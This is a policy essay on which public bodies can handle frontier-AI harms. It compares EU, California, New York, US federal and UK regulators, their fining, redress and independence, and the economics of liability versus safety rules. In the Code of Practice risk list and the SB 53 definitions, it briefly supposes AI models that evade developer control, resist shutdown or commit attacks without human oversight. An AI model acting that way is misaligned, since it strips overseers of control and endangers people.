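# AI regulators, compensation and economic stabilisation: which public body should handle which harm

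## Three economic jobs of government: regulation, redistribution and stabilisation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A government can make rules for companies, tax some people and pay others, and use interest rates and its own budget to keep employment and prices steady. Separate public bodies usually hold these powers, so a legislator who wants to deal with one of the harms people expect from frontier AI has to know which body can act on it.

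Suppose an insurance company in Lyon hands its claims work to an AI model and lays off a clerk. The European Commission is the nearest thing the European Union has to a regulator for frontier AI, and its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, it may fine a developer that fails to do so up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Artificial Intelligence Act explainer site gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which these enforcement powers took effect. These powers do not help the clerk, because her employer may have broken no rule, Article 101 does not provide compensation for people who suffer a loss, and the AI Office cannot cut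 interest rates to encourage other employers to hire. The French unemployment system pays her benefit, and the European Central Bank sets the interest rate.

Frontier AI strains all three kinds of power at once, because it could help attackers target critical infrastructure, shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and raise unemployment, either by replacing workers or by disappointing investors. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) reports that Warsh, chairman of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, discussed the danger to infrastructure and both routes to unemployment in a November 2026 speech, and called his staff's economic scenarios illustrative.

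### Musgrave's three functions

The economist Richard Musgrave set out the standard division of government's economic work in 1959. In his own short account, the encyclopedia article *Public Expenditures*, he names the functions allocation, distribution and stabilisation.

Allocation is the choice of how much of a country's resources should go to goods that markets undersupply. Musgrave calls these social goods, and his examples are national defence and the removal of smog. One person's use of such a good leaves as much for everyone else, and all consumers face more or less the same quantity. Each of them therefore has a reason to understate how much the good is worth to them, since they will enjoy it anyway and one contribution among millions makes no real difference. Musgrave points out that billing everyone would not solve this, because the hard part is knowing how much to charge. Voting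 has to reveal what the good is worth to people, as bidding does in a market, though it does so imperfectly. A published safety test of an AI model is similar in some ways, because one bank can read the results without using them up for the next, and every bank would prefer that another paid. The government carries out allocation by raising taxes to buy these goods, which it need not produce itself, as when it buys a road from a private builder.

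Distribution concerns who ends up with what. Musgrave thought economics could not determine which distribution is best, but he firmly favoured taxes and cash transfers as the way to change it. In his view, they do less damage than fixing wages or the return on capital, because fixing these prices leads firms to use resources badly. They also leave people freer than subsidised prices or free goods do, because recipients choose what to buy.

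Stabilisation is needed because a market economy does not guarantee the right amount of total spending. Too much causes inflation, and too little causes unemployment. The central bank can change the cost of credit, and the government can change its taxes, transfers or purchases. Musgrave preferred to cut or raise taxes in proportion to income, so that fighting unemployment would not also change the distribution of income. He allowed exceptions, such as when unemployment is concentrated in one region or when a public job is better for society than unemployment benefits.

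He imagined a separate budget for each function. The allocation budget balances over time. The distribution budget always balances, since it gives to some people whatever it takes from others. The stabilisation budget, by its nature, runs a surplus or a deficit. A real government combines the three in one set of accounts, so the reasons for a given payment can be hard to see afterwards.

Musgrave conceded that the separation is never complete. Governments subsidise what he called "merit wants", such as schooling and low-cost housing, partly because they think people would otherwise buy too little of them, but these subsidies often also serve distribution. He also warned that a majority may vote for larger public services because it expects someone else to pay. Economists still use the scheme, however. *Viability of the Political System* (2023), an article on public finance, describes it as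 the "gold standard" of the discipline, but criticises economists who accept it for neglecting distribution.

### Majone's version

In the 1990s, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone revised this classification to explain how European governments were changing. *From the Positive to the Regulatory State* (Majone, 1997) lists income redistribution, macroeconomic stabilisation and market regulation. In his scheme, redistribution covers transfers between people, regions or countries, as well as merit goods such as primary education and social insurance. Stabilisation aims at satisfactory growth and employment through fiscal, monetary, labour market and industrial policy. Regulation corrects market failures by making rules.

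Replacing "allocation" with "regulation" changes who pays to correct a shortfall. Musgrave's government spends public money, while Majone's regulator requires someone else to act. A government worried that AI models are not tested enough could pay a public laboratory to test them, which is allocation in Musgrave's sense, or it could require developers to run the tests themselves. Both might produce the same tests, but in the second case the developers would pay for them.

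Majone writes that all modern states do all three jobs but give them different weight. After the Second World War most Western European governments put redistribution and managing demand first, and they owned railways, telephone networks and power companies where Americans would have regulated private ones. In the 1970s unemployment and inflation rose together, which economists could not explain with the models of the day, and voters lost faith in state ownership. Governments sold the companies and then needed agencies to stop the new private monopolies from abusing their position. Majone calls the older pattern the positive state and the newer one the regulatory state.

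| | Positive state | Regulatory state |
|---|---|---|
| Main functions | Redistribution and macroeconomic stabilisation | Correcting market failures |
| Instruments | Taxing, borrowing and spending | Making rules |
| Where the political conflict happens | Over shares of the budget | Over who reviews and controls rule-making |
| Typical institutions | Parliament, ministries, nationalised firms, welfare services | Parliamentary committees, independent agencies and commissions, tribunals |
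| Key actors | Parties, civil servants, corporate groups | Single-issue movements, regulators, experts, judges |
| Accountability to voters | Direct | Indirect |

The last row of the table follows from the others. A minister who raises a tax answers to parliament and, at the next election, to voters. A regulator answers less directly, through the statute that defines its powers, a duty to give reasons, courts that review its decisions, and committees that question its head. Majone thinks these controls are enough when the task is to make a market work better, but that elected politicians should make the choices about who gains at whose expense.

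### Why rules cost the treasury so little

Majone (1994), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe*, traces most of the differences in the table to budget limits. Parliament limits a spending programme when it votes the money, and tax revenue limits how much parliament can spend. Regulation has no such limit because the people who comply with a rule pay for it. Majone calls the resources needed to produce regulations trivial compared with the cost of complying with them.

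In a hypothetical example, an agency spends €5 million a year on staff who write and police a testing rule, and twenty AI developers spend €10 million each to comply. The rule costs €205 million in all, but only €5 million appears in the public accounts. To give laid-off clerks €200 million, the government would have to raise the full amount through taxes or loans and justify spending it on them rather than on hospitals and schools.

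In Majone's account, this means that nobody sets a total for regulation, as parliament does for spending, and no office ranks one agency's rules against another's. Auditors regularly check spending programmes but not regulatory ones. Christopher DeMuth, who had overseen regulation at the US Office of Management and Budget, complained that regulation comes without good totals, only "endless lists of projects the government would like others to undertake." One remedy, proposed in 1983, was a "regulatory budget" that would cap the costs each agency could impose on others. The American budget office tried it experimentally, apparently with good results.

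The mechanism also affects officials' incentives. A well-known model of bureaucracy assumes that officials try to enlarge their budgets by hiding what their services cost. This assumption may fit a body that runs a large spending programme. But a regulator's own costs are mostly salaries, which parliament can estimate well enough, so economists who study regulators expect them to gain instead by giving interest groups favourable rules.

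Lodge (2008), in *Regulation, the Regulatory State and European Politics*, doubts that the regulatory state was as new as Majone's followers thought, since governments and railway companies were already fighting over regulation in the nineteenth century, and inspection and licensing are older still. This objection concerns the history and does not affect the argument about budgets. Lodge in fact repeats that argument, observing that deciding on rules, monitoring and punishing breaches cost far less than the changes that regulated firms must make. The public budget still limits rule-makers, however. Majone describes it as a soft constraint, and a regulator without staff to check compliance will have trouble enforcing its rules.

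### The European Community as the extreme case

If the argument is right, a government with almost no money should govern almost entirely by rules. The European Community, which became part of the European Union in 1993, was close to being such a government. Its 1990 budget was almost ECU 47 billion (the ECU was the accounting currency that preceded the euro). According to Majone's 1994 article, this was less than 1.3 per cent of the Community's gross domestic product and less than 4 per cent of what the member states' central governments spent. National and local governments, by comparison, were spending 45 to 50 per cent of what their countries produced. Support for agricultural markets took more than half of the Community's budget, and the rest could not pay for a serious industrial policy, a welfare programme or a job creation scheme.

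Yet the Community introduced almost 200 environmental directives, regulations and decisions in the two decades before 1987, when it first gained explicit authority to legislate on the environment. The Treaty of Rome, its founding treaty, had not mentioned the subject. Majone counts ten such measures in 1975, 20 in 1982 and 24 in 1985, and budget crises did little to slow the rise. By 1991 the Community was adding more rules to French law than the French authorities were. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, concludes that without an independent power to tax and spend, the Community had no alternative but to develop as "an almost pure type of regulatory state."

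The small budget explains why the Commission, the Community's executive, wanted to make rules but, as Majone acknowledges, not why others let it. Large exporting firms preferred one set of rules to twelve. The chemical industry had a further motive after the United States passed its Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, because a common European testing scheme let Europe negotiate with Washington as a bloc. Governments found it hard to tell whether their neighbours were enforcing an agreement or quietly sparing their own factories. The Commission's promise to enforce was easier to believe because it dealt with firms in every country and would lose credibility with all of them if it went easy on one.

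An AI regulator that can make rules but has little money will tend to answer each new problem with a rule, even when a payment would solve it better. If parliament asks it to help the Lyon clerk, it is likely to respond with a rule, perhaps a duty to give notice or a limit on how insurers may use the model. Either could impose large costs on firms and customers without any of the money reaching her.

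### Market failure, compensation, stabilisers and independence

A market failure occurs when markets left alone waste resources. Majone lists monopoly power, negative externalities (harm to outsiders that the firm does not pay for), incomplete information, and too few public goods. If a developer's model helps criminals break into hospital computers and the developer bears none of the hospitals' costs, those costs are an externality. Majone adds that a market failure is only an initial reason to intervene, since intervention can also fail. Firms may capture the regulator, or parliament may give it goals too vague to enforce. On the usual definition, the clerk's lost wage is not in itself a market failure. Her employer found a cheaper way to process claims, which is how markets normally work, so the case for helping her has to rest on something other than efficiency.

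Redistribution means moving income or wealth from some people to others by public decision. Compensation is payment to people for a particular loss, whether or not anyone was at fault. The two often overlap, as when general taxes fund payments to victims, but they have different aims and can need very different sums. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises total output and the pay of workers whose skills complement it, but cuts the pay of workers it can replace. A tax on the winners can then leave every worker better off than before. In the model, the tax rate needed to compensate the losers eventually falls as AI improves, because the winners' pay grows faster than the losers' pay shrinks, but the rate needed to keep the two groups' pay at a fixed ratio rises.

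A small example with two equal groups, each earning 100 before AI, shows why. At first the losers' pay falls to 80 and the winners' rises to 200. A 10 per cent tax on the winners, paid to the losers, makes up the loss of 20. Later the losers earn 60 and the winners 500, and a tax of 8 per cent is enough to make up the loss of 40. If the aim is instead that winners never take home more than twice what losers do, the tax starts at about 7 per cent and rises to about 25. A legislator who wants AI's losers "made whole" is therefore asking for something different from one who wants them to keep up, and keeping up becomes far more expensive over time.

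An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that supports incomes in a downturn without a new decision by legislators. Brookings' *What are automatic stabilizers* gives the usual examples: a household whose income drops owes less tax and may qualify for unemployment insurance or food assistance. The clerk's unemployment benefit compensates her for part of her lost wage, and also helps stabilise the income of the shops where she spends it. The arrangement works best when a recession is short and the worker then finds a similar job, which may not happen when AI causes the job loss.

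An independent agency is a public body that works outside the chain of command of central government departments. Majone gives two reasons to set one up. It gathers expertise, and it lets a government make a promise that the next government cannot easily break. He considers the second reason more important, because politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to keep to a policy whose benefits arrive later.

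In the United States that promise is now much weaker. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of regulatory commissions from dismissal without cause. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Court struck down the protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, and on the same day upheld a narrow one for the Federal Reserve. Congress had created many other agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). So an American AI regulator could still have its own staff, budget and statute, but Congress could probably not stop a president from dismissing its leaders over policy. The Federal Reserve,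 which handles stabilisation, has kept some of the protection that Majone thought regulators needed.

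## Checking what an AI regulator can do

A public body's name is a poor guide to its powers. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot order a developer to do anything. In California, the office that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires also receives reports of dangerous AI incidents. A legislator who wants to give an AI regulator responsibility for handling a harm should therefore first answer nine questions about the law behind that regulator.

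1. Which constitutional or treaty power does the law rest on, and what does that power leave out?
2. Which harms does the law cover?
3. Can the regulator keep a model off the market, or take it off?
4. Can it fine a developer, and how much?
5. Where does the money from fines go?
6. Can it make a firm pay the people it has harmed?
7. Can it charge the industry, and for what purpose?
8. How much money and how many staff does it have?
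9. Who can dismiss its leaders?

The table gives the answers for five cases as of December 2026. The federal column covers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department.

| | EU AI Office | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | US federal bodies | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Internal-market article of the EU treaty | State statute, in force since January 2026 | State statute, in force from 1 January 2027 | FTC: 1914 statute. CAISI: no regulatory statute | None; part of a ministry |
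| Harms covered | Four named systemic risks and any others developers identify; banned uses; lack of transparency | Catastrophic risk, with thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage | Close to California's | FTC: unfair or deceptive business practices. CAISI: security testing | Research on serious security risks |
| Restrict a model | Yes, including recall | No | No | FTC: can forbid an unlawful practice. CAISI: no | No |
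| Fines | 3% of turnover or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for banned uses | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | FTC: mainly for breaking its rules or orders | None |
| Where fines go | EU general budget | The state, not victims | The state, not victims | US Treasury | – |
| Order redress | No | No | No | FTC: in limited cases | No |
| Charge the industry | Only for its own enforcement costs and for tests | No | Only for the new office's running costs | No charge on AI developers | No |
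| Money and staff | 71 people in two enforcement units, about 40 more posts in 2027 | No dedicated regulator | New office in the financial regulator | Congress votes the budgets | Ministry budget; began with £100 million in 2023 |
| Independence | Part of the European Commission | Elected attorney general enforces | Elected attorney general sues | President can dismiss FTC commissioners | Answers to a minister |

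None of the five can tax AI developers to pay people who lose out, and only the FTC can obtain money for victims.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any body in the table. It enforces one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that companies build on those models.

For AI models, the European Commission can demand documents and run its own tests before it orders a recall or imposes a fine. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that these tests can extend to the source code. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and drop the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The Commission can fine a developer as heavily for withholding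 a document as for breaking a safety rule.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems in July 2026. The Office alone now supervises most products built on a model developed by the same company or group. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors can enter business premises, examine books and data, question staff and seal rooms. It can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. National authorities still supervise employers that only use another firm's product. If the insurer in Lyon had bought its claims system from a frontier developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a French authority would supervise the insurer.

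Fines under the new provisions go into the EU's general budget. Article 101, which covers fines on model developers, doesn't specify where they go, but the EU's ordinary financial rules send Commission fines to the same budget. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion neglects its security duties, and criminals use its model to do €200 million of damage to hospitals. The Commission could fine the developer up to €300 million, more than enough to cover the damage, but the hospitals would have no claim on that money. They would have to sue, for example under product liability law.

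The Office can collect money in only two other ways, both of which cover the cost of supervision. It can recover the full cost of its work on a case from a company that broke the rules, and developers of some high-risk systems must pay for the tests that the law requires before sale.

The Office also has few staff. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), the unit for regulation and compliance and the unit for the risks of the most advanced models together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, bringing the total to around 111. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments promise the Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so EU budget negotiators still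 decide how much it gets. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the panel's first meeting, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but the person who made it will not receive any money as a result.

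### Why the AI Act cannot tax or protect jobs

More staff would not let the Office help the Lyon clerk, because the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it a power, and Article 114 lets the European Parliament and the member states' governments harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The governments can approve such laws by a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the population, so no single government can block them.

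Article 114(2) excludes taxation, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employed persons from this power. The member states wanted to keep a veto, or at least a separate procedure, for matters so closely tied to national budgets and labour markets.

The EU can still act on taxes and employment, but only under other articles that are harder to use. Harmonising taxes requires every government to agree. Article 153 covers working conditions but excludes pay, and it also requires unanimity on social security and on protecting workers whose contracts end. An amendment to the AI Act that taxed developers and paid the proceeds to displaced workers would conflict with Article 114(2) on both the tax and the provision for workers.

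The exclusion still allows a market law to affect workers incidentally, because the EU's Court of Justice looks at a law's main aim and content when it checks the law's legal basis. Article 26(7) of the AI Act, for example, requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The July amendments postponed this duty to December 2027 for most of the systems it covers. The duty would not have helped the clerk much anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and the insurer's model only processes claims. The Act also lets member states protect workers better than it does, so France could pass a stricter rule.

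### Does the Code of Practice cover job loss?

The treaty decides what the AI Act may do, while the harms that developers actually look for depend largely on a code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to assess four "specified systemic risks" for every model powerful enough to fall under the chapter:

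- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from helping people carry out attacks or cause accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, from enabling large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

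Job loss and economic disruption are not on this list. The closest wording is in the instructions for finding further risks, which require developers to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's long set of examples to draw on includes "economic security" and concentration of power, but not unemployment or wages.

A developer or the AI Office might be able to read mass unemployment into "economic security". Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A sudden collapse of office employment might well meet all three conditions. Developers must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office, so the Office could write to them about it. But the developer carries out the assessment, and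 it has little reason to conclude that its customers' savings on staff are an unacceptable risk.

Even if a developer did reach this conclusion, the remedies would be a poor fit. The Code's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, releasing it in stages, and keeping it off the market. These make sense for a model that can help design a pathogen. To protect the clerk's job, the developer would have to train its model to refuse to process insurance claims, and her employer could then buy another model.

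The Code's rules on reporting serious incidents have the same gap. According to the Artificial Intelligence Act explainer site, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. No deadline applies to redundancies, so a regulator that relied on these reports might never learn of 10,000 dismissals.

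The Code is also voluntary. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Christoph named Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed by May 2026.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by the size of the harm and how the model causes it.

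On size, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
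- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not count a fall in the value of shares as loss of property.

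If a model attacked a port's computers on its own and destroyed $1.2 billion of property, the incident would meet the definition. Twenty thousand insurance clerks who each lost $60,000 a year in wages would together lose $1.2 billion a year, but that loss would not qualify, because lost wages are not damage to property, thousands of separate decisions by employers are not a single incident, and processing a claim is not an attack or a crime. A $1 trillion fall in AI shares caused by disappointed investors selling would not qualify either. California legislators therefore need another law and another body to deal with unemployment or a crash in AI shares.

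The elected attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements, or doesn't follow its own framework. A developer that met all these requirements and still caused a disaster would owe no penalty under the statute. Nobody can use the statute to stop a release.

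The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act does require incident reports within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee large developers. The act's duties do not start until 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 New York is not yet supervising developers under it.

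The federal government has tried to override laws like these. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it found too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states on the list. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind developers unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

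### Bodies that test models but cannot give orders

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute probably know as much about frontier models as any public body. Both test models by agreement with developers, often before release, but neither can require access or stop a launch. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister can expand, redirect or close it without an Act of Parliament. Legislators can ask either body to assess how dangerous a model is, but need another body to act on the findings.

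By contrast, the FTC can take any company to court or before its own judges for unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not AI is involved. In 2025 it ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the product's limits. Its statute includes no duty to test frontier models and does not treat redundancies as unfair to consumers.

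### Regulators that get money to victims

Financial regulators go further than the FTC, and two of them show how a rule-making body can also compensate people.

Under section 404 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a group of firms to run a redress scheme. It must first find signs that firms have broken the rules widely or regularly, and that consumers have suffered losses for which a court would give them a remedy. Each firm must then review its past cases, decide whether it broke the rules and whether that caused a loss, calculate the loss and pay it. Customers who disagree with the result can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA used this power in 2022 for steelworkers whose financial advisers had wrongly told them to leave the British Steel Pension Scheme. The compensation does not pass through the FCA's accounts,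 and the FCA's fines go to the Treasury after it deducts its enforcement costs.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects the money first, then distributes it. Before 2002, penalties it won went to the Treasury, even when a company had defrauded thousands of investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of that year let the SEC put penalties into a "Fair Fund" for the victims. The SEC proposes a plan for sharing out the fund, appoints an administrator, and invites investors to file claims.

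WorldCom, a telephone company that had overstated its income by billions of dollars and gone bankrupt, was one of the first large cases. In 2003 a federal court approved a penalty of $2.25 billion, which WorldCom settled by paying $500 million in cash and $250 million in shares of the reorganised company. Investors received the $750 million, which was a third of the nominal penalty and a small fraction of shareholders' losses, since WorldCom had been worth well over $100 billion at its peak. The payment also came out of a bankrupt estate, and so partly at the expense of creditors.

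An AI regulator would need several things to do the same, and most of them would have to come from the legislature. The first is a clear power in its statute. For decades the FTC recovered money for consumers under a provision that mentioned only injunctions, which are court orders to stop doing something. In 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision did not cover money, and the FTC had to fall back on slower and narrower procedures. If an AI statute only lets the regulator require "appropriate measures", a court could likewise hold that this does not cover money.

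The regulator also needs a way to find the victims. A bank knows its customers and what they paid, so the FCA can tell it to search its files. When criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the developer may have no record of the patients whose operations were cancelled. The regulator would have to invite claims, as the SEC does, and check them, which takes staff or a paid administrator. It would also need a formula for the loss, which is easier to write for an overcharged loan than for a delayed operation. Finally, the developer must be able to pay. After a disaster that meets California's definition, a small developer could be bankrupt, as WorldCom was, and a legislature that wanted victims to receive the full amount would have to require insurance or provide other money.

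This could work for the imaginary hospitals. If the EU changed its law so that the AI Office could pay fines into a fund, €200 million of the €300 million could go to them and the rest to the budget. Even a generous redress power would not help the clerk, because her employer broke no rule. The FCA's scheme gives people faster access to a right that a court would already recognise, and a Fair Fund requires a breach of the law.

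### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independence

A regulator with all these powers might still change course with every election if politicians can dismiss its leaders. In March 2025, President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the FTC, although its statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the dismissal letters alleged none of these and said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The removals led to *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

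The Court divided six to three, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The majority reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in one president, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. In its view, the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases in its own tribunals and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The Court declined to fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises it when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties".

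Nearly every power in the checklist (ordering a developer to withdraw a model, fining it, making it pay victims) is a power against private parties. Under the rule, the more of these powers Congress gives a federal AI regulator, the less it can protect the regulator's leaders from the president. The old precedent's observation that an agency with no executive power need not follow the rule still stands. A panel that only tested models and published its results might still be exempt, so the United States could perhaps have an independent body that measures AI risks and a separate one, under the president's control, that acts on them.

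The Federal Reserve's exemption comes from *Trump v. Cook*, in which the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job, by five votes to four according to Texas Standard. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses a narrower ground, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. An AI regulator could not easily rely on either argument, since it has no comparable history and a right to be heard would only delay a dismissal. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

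The ruling concerns the president and federal officers, so it does not apply to New York or California, where separately elected attorneys general enforce the AI statutes. It does not affect Europe either, but the EU's AI Office is also not an independent agency. It is part of a European Commission department, and it promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as policing it. The EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some independence from those governments but none from the commissioners.

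The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still take back powers it had delegated on the assumption of independence, require Senate approval for more officials, or write procedures that the president cannot waive. Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to take part in any decision, or more than a bare majority to approve it, which on a bipartisan commission would usually mean winning a vote from the other party. These rules restrain a president who wants the regulator to act, but do little about one who wants it to do nothing. If the Senate had left too many seats empty, the minimum would also prevent the commission from lawfully ordering a developer to withdraw a dangerous frontier model, however urgent the case.

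## Sorting AI harms by the response they need

Once legislators know what the AI regulator can do, they need to decide which harms to give it. They can do most of this sorting by asking six questions.

1. Can a rule prevent the harm at an acceptable cost? If so, the regulator should act before anyone gets hurt.
2. Can money repair it? If not, prevention is worth a much higher price.
3. Can anyone trace it to an identifiable party? If so, that party can pay the victims. If not, the money has to come from a wider group.
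4. Can that party, or its insurer, afford to pay? If not, the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough, and victims will need another source of money.
5. Is it a real loss, or a transfer in which other people gain? A transfer leaves gains that the government can tax, and a rule that stopped it would stop the gains too.
6. Is it large enough to move total employment, prices or the financial system? If so, the central bank and the treasury have to act as well.

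The answers can point to several institutions, so the whole list is worth going through even when an early answer seems decisive.

### Lawsuits and safety rules

The law can make a company more careful in two ways. Under liability, the people it harms can sue for damages afterwards, so it takes precautions to avoid paying. Under safety regulation, a public body tells it beforehand which precautions to take. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (*Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984). He argued that the choice depends on four factors: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. He thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards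 to health and the environment.

Shavell set out the mathematics in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on care, and an accident causing harm *h* then happens with probability *p(x)*. The expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. A company that thinks only about lawsuits considers *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the company's assets. If sued, it pays the smaller of *h* and *y*, because it cannot pay more than it has. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the company bears less than the full cost and spends too little on safety.

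*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses a numerical example to show how large the gap can be. A developer has $5 billion in assets, and its model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can do nothing or choose one of three safety programmes. The table gives the cost of each choice, assuming that victims always sue and that the developer must pay however careful it was.

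| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The $200 million programme is best for society, but the developer does best with the $10 million one, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $5 billion however large the disaster. If victims had only a one-in-ten chance of suing successfully, the developer would do best to spend nothing.

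Ramakrishnan uses these figures to argue for negligence, a rule under which the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Because enough care frees the developer from liability altogether, it has a reason to take more. On these numbers, though, the rule would increase care only up to a point. If courts treated the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the developer would adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If they demanded the $200 million programme, it would go back to the $10 million one and accept the risk of liability. A regulator that could forbid the release would get the $200 million programme. Real developers also worry about their reputation, and some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake, so the table probably understates how much care they take.

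Whether a developer could pay depends on its size and the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem, but found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could all meet a claim of that size, while many start-ups could not. The start-ups' finances have changed quickly since then, so a legislator would need their latest accounts. Ramakrishnan also considers a trillion-dollar disaster, 50 times Trout's figure, and expects the worst cases to bankrupt even the richest developers. A developer facing a ruinous claim might rush out riskier models to try to earn enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose.

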